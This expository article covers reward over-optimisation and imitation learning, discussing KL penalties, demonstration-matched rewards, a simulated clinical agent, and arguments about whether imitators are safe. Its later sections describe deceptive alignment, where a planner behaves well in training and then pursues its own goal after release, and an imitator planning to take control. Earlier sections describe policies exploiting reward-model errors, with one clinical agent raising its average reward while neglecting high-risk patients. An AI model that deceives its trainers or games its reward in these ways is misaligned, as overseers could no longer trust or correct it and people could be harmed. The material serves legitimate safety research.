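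Gao and colleagues separate several causes of the gap between proxy and gold scores, one of which is noise. Suppose that a proxy score is the true quality plus independent random error, and that both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. This kind of noise makes the gains from optimisation smaller than they look, but it never makes the true score fall.

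They attribute the fall mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more of it no longer helps. The third route is a problem of this second kind.

In these experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. In the driver's case too, changing $\beta$ only selects a row of the table. Fresh comparisons, by contrast, would soon expose the reward model's error to judges, because at $\beta = 0.5$ about 93% of random pairs of trips would include the third route. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds,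 with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by $k_2\, d \log k$.

The gold model made these measurements affordable, but it left out one source of error. Human judges sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, whereas the gold score was correct by definition. The models are also several generations old, so the fitted constants don't show how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model in 2026. The general pattern is more likely to last because it follows from extrapolation rather than from anything specific to GPT-3.

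### Stopping at the demonstrator's score

Demonstrations can also indicate when to stop. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to match the score of a demonstration instead of getting the highest score possible. Their method, Reward Calibration from Demonstration (RCfD), uses the reward

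$$r_{RCfD}(x, y) = -\big(\hat r(x, y) - \hat r(x, y_D)\big)^2,$$

where $y_D$ is the demonstrated answer to prompt $x$. The policy can write something quite different from the demonstration without losing reward, as long as the reward model scores the two about equally. An answer that scores far higher loses as much as one that scores far lower.

For the driver's 80 slow trips and 20 quick ones, the average penalty is 7.2 for the slow route, 28.8 for the quick route and 52 for the third. A policy trained this way would avoid the third route but always take the slow one and get a reward of 4. If we kept only the quick trips, the penalties would be 36, 0 and 4, and the policy would always take the quick route. RCfD therefore depends on good demonstrations, much as cloning does. Rita and colleagues used selected demonstrations, such as positive film reviews and summaries that annotators had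 confidently preferred.

In the film-review test, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters continued reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. Training without a KL penalty produced almost the highest possible reward, but another language model rated the text's naturalness close to zero. A well-chosen penalty prevented this, but finding it took many training runs, and the best value of $\beta$ depended on what the researchers wanted to optimise. RCfD needed no such search, and its reviews were about as natural as those of an SFT model and more reliably positive.

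For summaries of Reddit posts, the results were as follows, with the last two columns again from a language model acting as judge:

| Method | Reward-model score | Length in tokens | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| SFT | 0.03 | 44 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning, no KL penalty | 5.64 | 95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning, tuned KL penalty | 3.92 | 136 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
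| RCfD | 4.17 | 138 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| RCfD, with length as a second score | 4.23 | 39 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Here training without a penalty did no obvious harm. The summaries were more than twice as long as the demonstrations, but the model's summaries had been even longer before training, at 115 tokens. Rita and colleagues suggest that this reward model, which was trained on several sets of human preferences, was better than the sentiment classifier. So no particular amount of training makes over-optimisation inevitable.

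RCfD matched the demonstrations' score almost exactly, yet its summaries were more than three times as long, because matching a score constrains only what that score measures. When the researchers added length as a second score to match, the summaries shrank to the length of the demonstrations, and no one had to choose how to weight length against quality.

The comparison with SFT shows that matching the demonstrations' reward scores is less restrictive than copying their text. The SFT model learned the right length but wrote much worse summaries than the demonstrations, while RCfD's were rated higher than the demonstrations. The ratings came from a language model, which may favour text that resembles its own, so human ratings would be more convincing. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that RCfD carries over any bias in the demonstrations that affects their scores.

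### A rising average with worse results for high-risk patients

Reinforcement learning can discard something valuable from the demonstrations even when the reward has no errors. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, built simulated medical tasks in which a fixed formula calculates the reward. In one, an agent can ask about up to 12 findings, such as declining kidney function, before it approves, changes, refuses or escalates a request to refill a prescription. The reward is the value of the final decision, given the patient's hidden level of risk, minus 0.03 for each question.

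They fine-tuned MedGemma, a medical language model with 4 billion parameters, on 800 demonstrations of careful questioning, then trained it further with GRPO. In these results, "value" is the average reward on new cases:

| Policy | Value, all cases | Value, high-risk cases | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After SFT | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

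Imitation made the agent more careful. This helped high-risk patients but wasted questions on everyone else, so the overall value fell. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall value well above its original level, but lowered the value for high-risk patients to far below the untrained model's.

Only 7 of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The table implies that the average gain on the other 53 was about 0.15 per case, slightly less than the loss of 0.16 on each high-risk case. A high-risk case would have to count about seven times as much as any other for the final policy to be worse than the SFT policy. Training succeeded by the reward the researchers specified, but whether it made the agent better depends on how much more a missed danger should count.

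The agent asked 1.5 fewer questions, which Murphy and Saenz give as the reason for the gain. That accounts for only about 0.045 of the 0.113 rise in overall value, so the agent must also have made different final decisions. On every high-risk case, at least one of 12 attempts still came close to the best possible result. The policy could still behave carefully, but it no longer did so reliably.

The researchers also tried giving extra credit during training for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient. On a separate diagnosis task, this raised the average overall value from 0.285 to 0.313 in three training runs. On the refill task it barely helped, and the value for high-risk patients still ended at 0.043.

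Staying close to imitation would have protected those patients only because the demonstrations were careful. In another experiment on the diagnosis task, Murphy and Saenz removed 70% of the high-risk demonstrations. The clone had a good overall value of 0.337 but scored −0.285 on high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning with the extra credit raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but the share of high-risk cases with at least one near-ideal attempt in 12 fell from 100% to 14%. When they removed all the high-risk demonstrations, the clone never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning had no such choices to reinforce.

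These are small experiments on simulated patients, and the refill results come from a single training run for each method. They are good evidence that an average can hide this kind of damage, but weaker evidence of how often it happens.

### What a copying agent would never do

Errors like these have led some researchers to argue that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning, even if it performs worse. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, describes and then criticises this idea in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines a "copycat", an agent that predicts what its user would do in its situation and does that. Its main attraction is that it never does anything its user wouldn't do. For example, it won't plot to take over the world unless the user would in its place. This guarantee is simple and doesn't require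 anyone to write down what counts as harm.

Christiano thinks the obvious objections to imitation can be answered. If people are bad at a task, they can demonstrate it with the help of another AI system, and the copycat can imitate what they do together. His main objection is that a machine's abilities differ from a person's, so it can't copy the person exactly in any complicated setting, and it is unclear what the best inexact copy would be.

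His example is a person who shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, taking about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose it fails with probability $q$ and otherwise stacks the blocks slowly. The person never stacks slowly, so if each makes one independent attempt, the two attempts look the same with probability $0.05\,q$. This is highest at $q = 1$, when the robot fails every time.

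Other measures of similarity also rank constant failure as closest to the person's behaviour. The KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the robot's, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_D)$, is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, but only $\ln(1/0.05)$, or about 3, if it always fails. Reversing the divergence, as the cloning loss does, gives the same result. The fast stacks add a huge loss that the robot can't reduce, and the only part it can change, $-0.05 \ln q$, is lowest when it always fails.

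The user wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the person never does. The calculation treats a slow stack and a fast one as completely different, and a measure that counted them as similar would give a better result. But choosing such a measure means deciding which differences matter, which is already a judgement about what is good. The example also breaks the assumption in Foster and colleagues' cloning bound that some available policy matches the demonstrator.

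In his essay, Christiano concludes that the sensible response is to return to maximising something, such as a reward inferred from the person's behaviour or a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended action. He would still like to repair direct imitation, because maximisation has its own dangers.

### Whether an accurate imitator could be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the narrower argument that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to tell apart from one.

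This argument allows the imitator to make ordinary mistakes, such as a robot knocking over blocks too often. It requires that the imitator never make one particular kind of very large error, such as successfully planning to take over the world, even in situations that its training data did not contain.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. Two are the hardest to dismiss because they concern an imitator that fits its training data very well, so good test results would not be reassuring. In his 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger raises one of these. He argues that human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that learns to predict them and is biased towards simple explanations should end up with something like a planning process inside it.

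As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the objection, the model might learn to plan too well. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a person would", and if both fit the recorded actions, the model may adopt the simpler one. It would then look for the best plan, which for many goals might begin with taking control of people and resources.

They reply that the two rules don't fit the data equally well. People are visibly imperfect planners, and nobody in the records takes over the world in order to secure a goal. Even if people acted optimally in a few contexts, a model that predicted perfect planning there and ordinary human behaviour everywhere else would be oddly complicated. They also say the objection switches between two meanings of competence, one close enough to human behaviour to fit the data and another extreme enough to be dangerous.

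A rough calculation supports the first part of this reply. Suppose the optimal rule takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the human rule, so a learner with a simplicity prior initially treats it as $2^{100}$ times more probable. Each recorded decision that is twice as probable under the human rule halves this ratio, so after 100 such decisions the two rules are equally probable. Large data sets contain far more than 100 examples of people planning imperfectly.

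The calculation is weaker against a mixed rule that acts as a person would wherever there are data and optimally everywhere else. Recorded decisions provide no evidence against such a rule, so the case against it depends on its complexity. Cohen and Hutter argue reasonably that it would be complicated, but they have not measured which rules are simple for large neural networks.

The second objection, deceptive alignment, would be even harder to detect. Cohen and Hutter adapt it from 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues. In this scenario, the network contains a planner with its own goal. The planner imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its goal after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that nothing in training would give such a planner a reason to think about a world that continues after the next update. They add that its only useful contribution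 during training would be to approve the imitation every time. A fixed "yes" would do that equally well, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They say this second reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

Even accurate imitation leaves some uncertainty, because the historical record shows what people have done with human abilities, and nobody has had the power that a very capable AI system might have. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AI systems with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's point that few people would accept extinction still applies to such a system, but their observation that no human has ever taken control is weaker evidence of how it would behave.

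Christiano's objection and Cohen and Hutter's defence are therefore compatible. He shows that inexact copying can produce behaviour the user would never choose, and they argue that this behaviour is very unlikely to be catastrophic. Imitation can still be unsafe in the ordinary sense. The clone that never chose emergency treatment would have endangered patients, even though it posed no threat to humanity.

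### What a penalty towards a clone preserves

Once developers train a clone with reinforcement learning, it is no longer a pure imitator and Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover it. Cohen and Hutter consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous. Developers usually try to keep some of the imitator's safety by adding a KL penalty, but *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail. When the reference policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, which allows for uncertainty about that person, the penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent, because the agent can stay close to the prediction while acting unlike the person.

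The driver's clone is a Bayesian prediction of this kind. The driver never takes the third route, so the penalty for differing from him would be infinite for any policy that ever took it. For a policy that always takes the third route, the penalty for differing from the clone is only $\beta \ln 103$, or about $4.6\,\beta$. A hundred times as many recorded trips, none by the third route, would only double it. In a situation missing from the recordings, the clone gives all three actions equal probability, so the penalty for always choosing the same one is only $\beta \ln 3$, or about $1.1\,\beta$. The penalty is therefore weakest where demonstrations are fewest, which is also where the reward model is most likely to be wrong.

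Reinforcement learning can find good actions missing from the recordings only if the policy gives them at least a small probability. But this coverage also lets training find actions that the reward model overrates.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Their alternative uses an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. In the driver's case, the system would ask him about the third route before trying it, and he would mention the bridge. The method has a formal guarantee, but so far it takes too much computation to use without approximations.

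An ordinary KL penalty can be adjusted only in strength. At $\beta = 10$, the policy takes the third route 1.9% of the time, but it takes the slow route 67% of the time and averages 5.8. At $\beta = 2$, the slow route's share falls to 15% and the average rises to 8.1, but the policy ends up at the closed bridge on one trip in ten. The penalty depends only on how often the clone takes each route, so it is the same whether the driver avoided a route for a good reason or out of habit.
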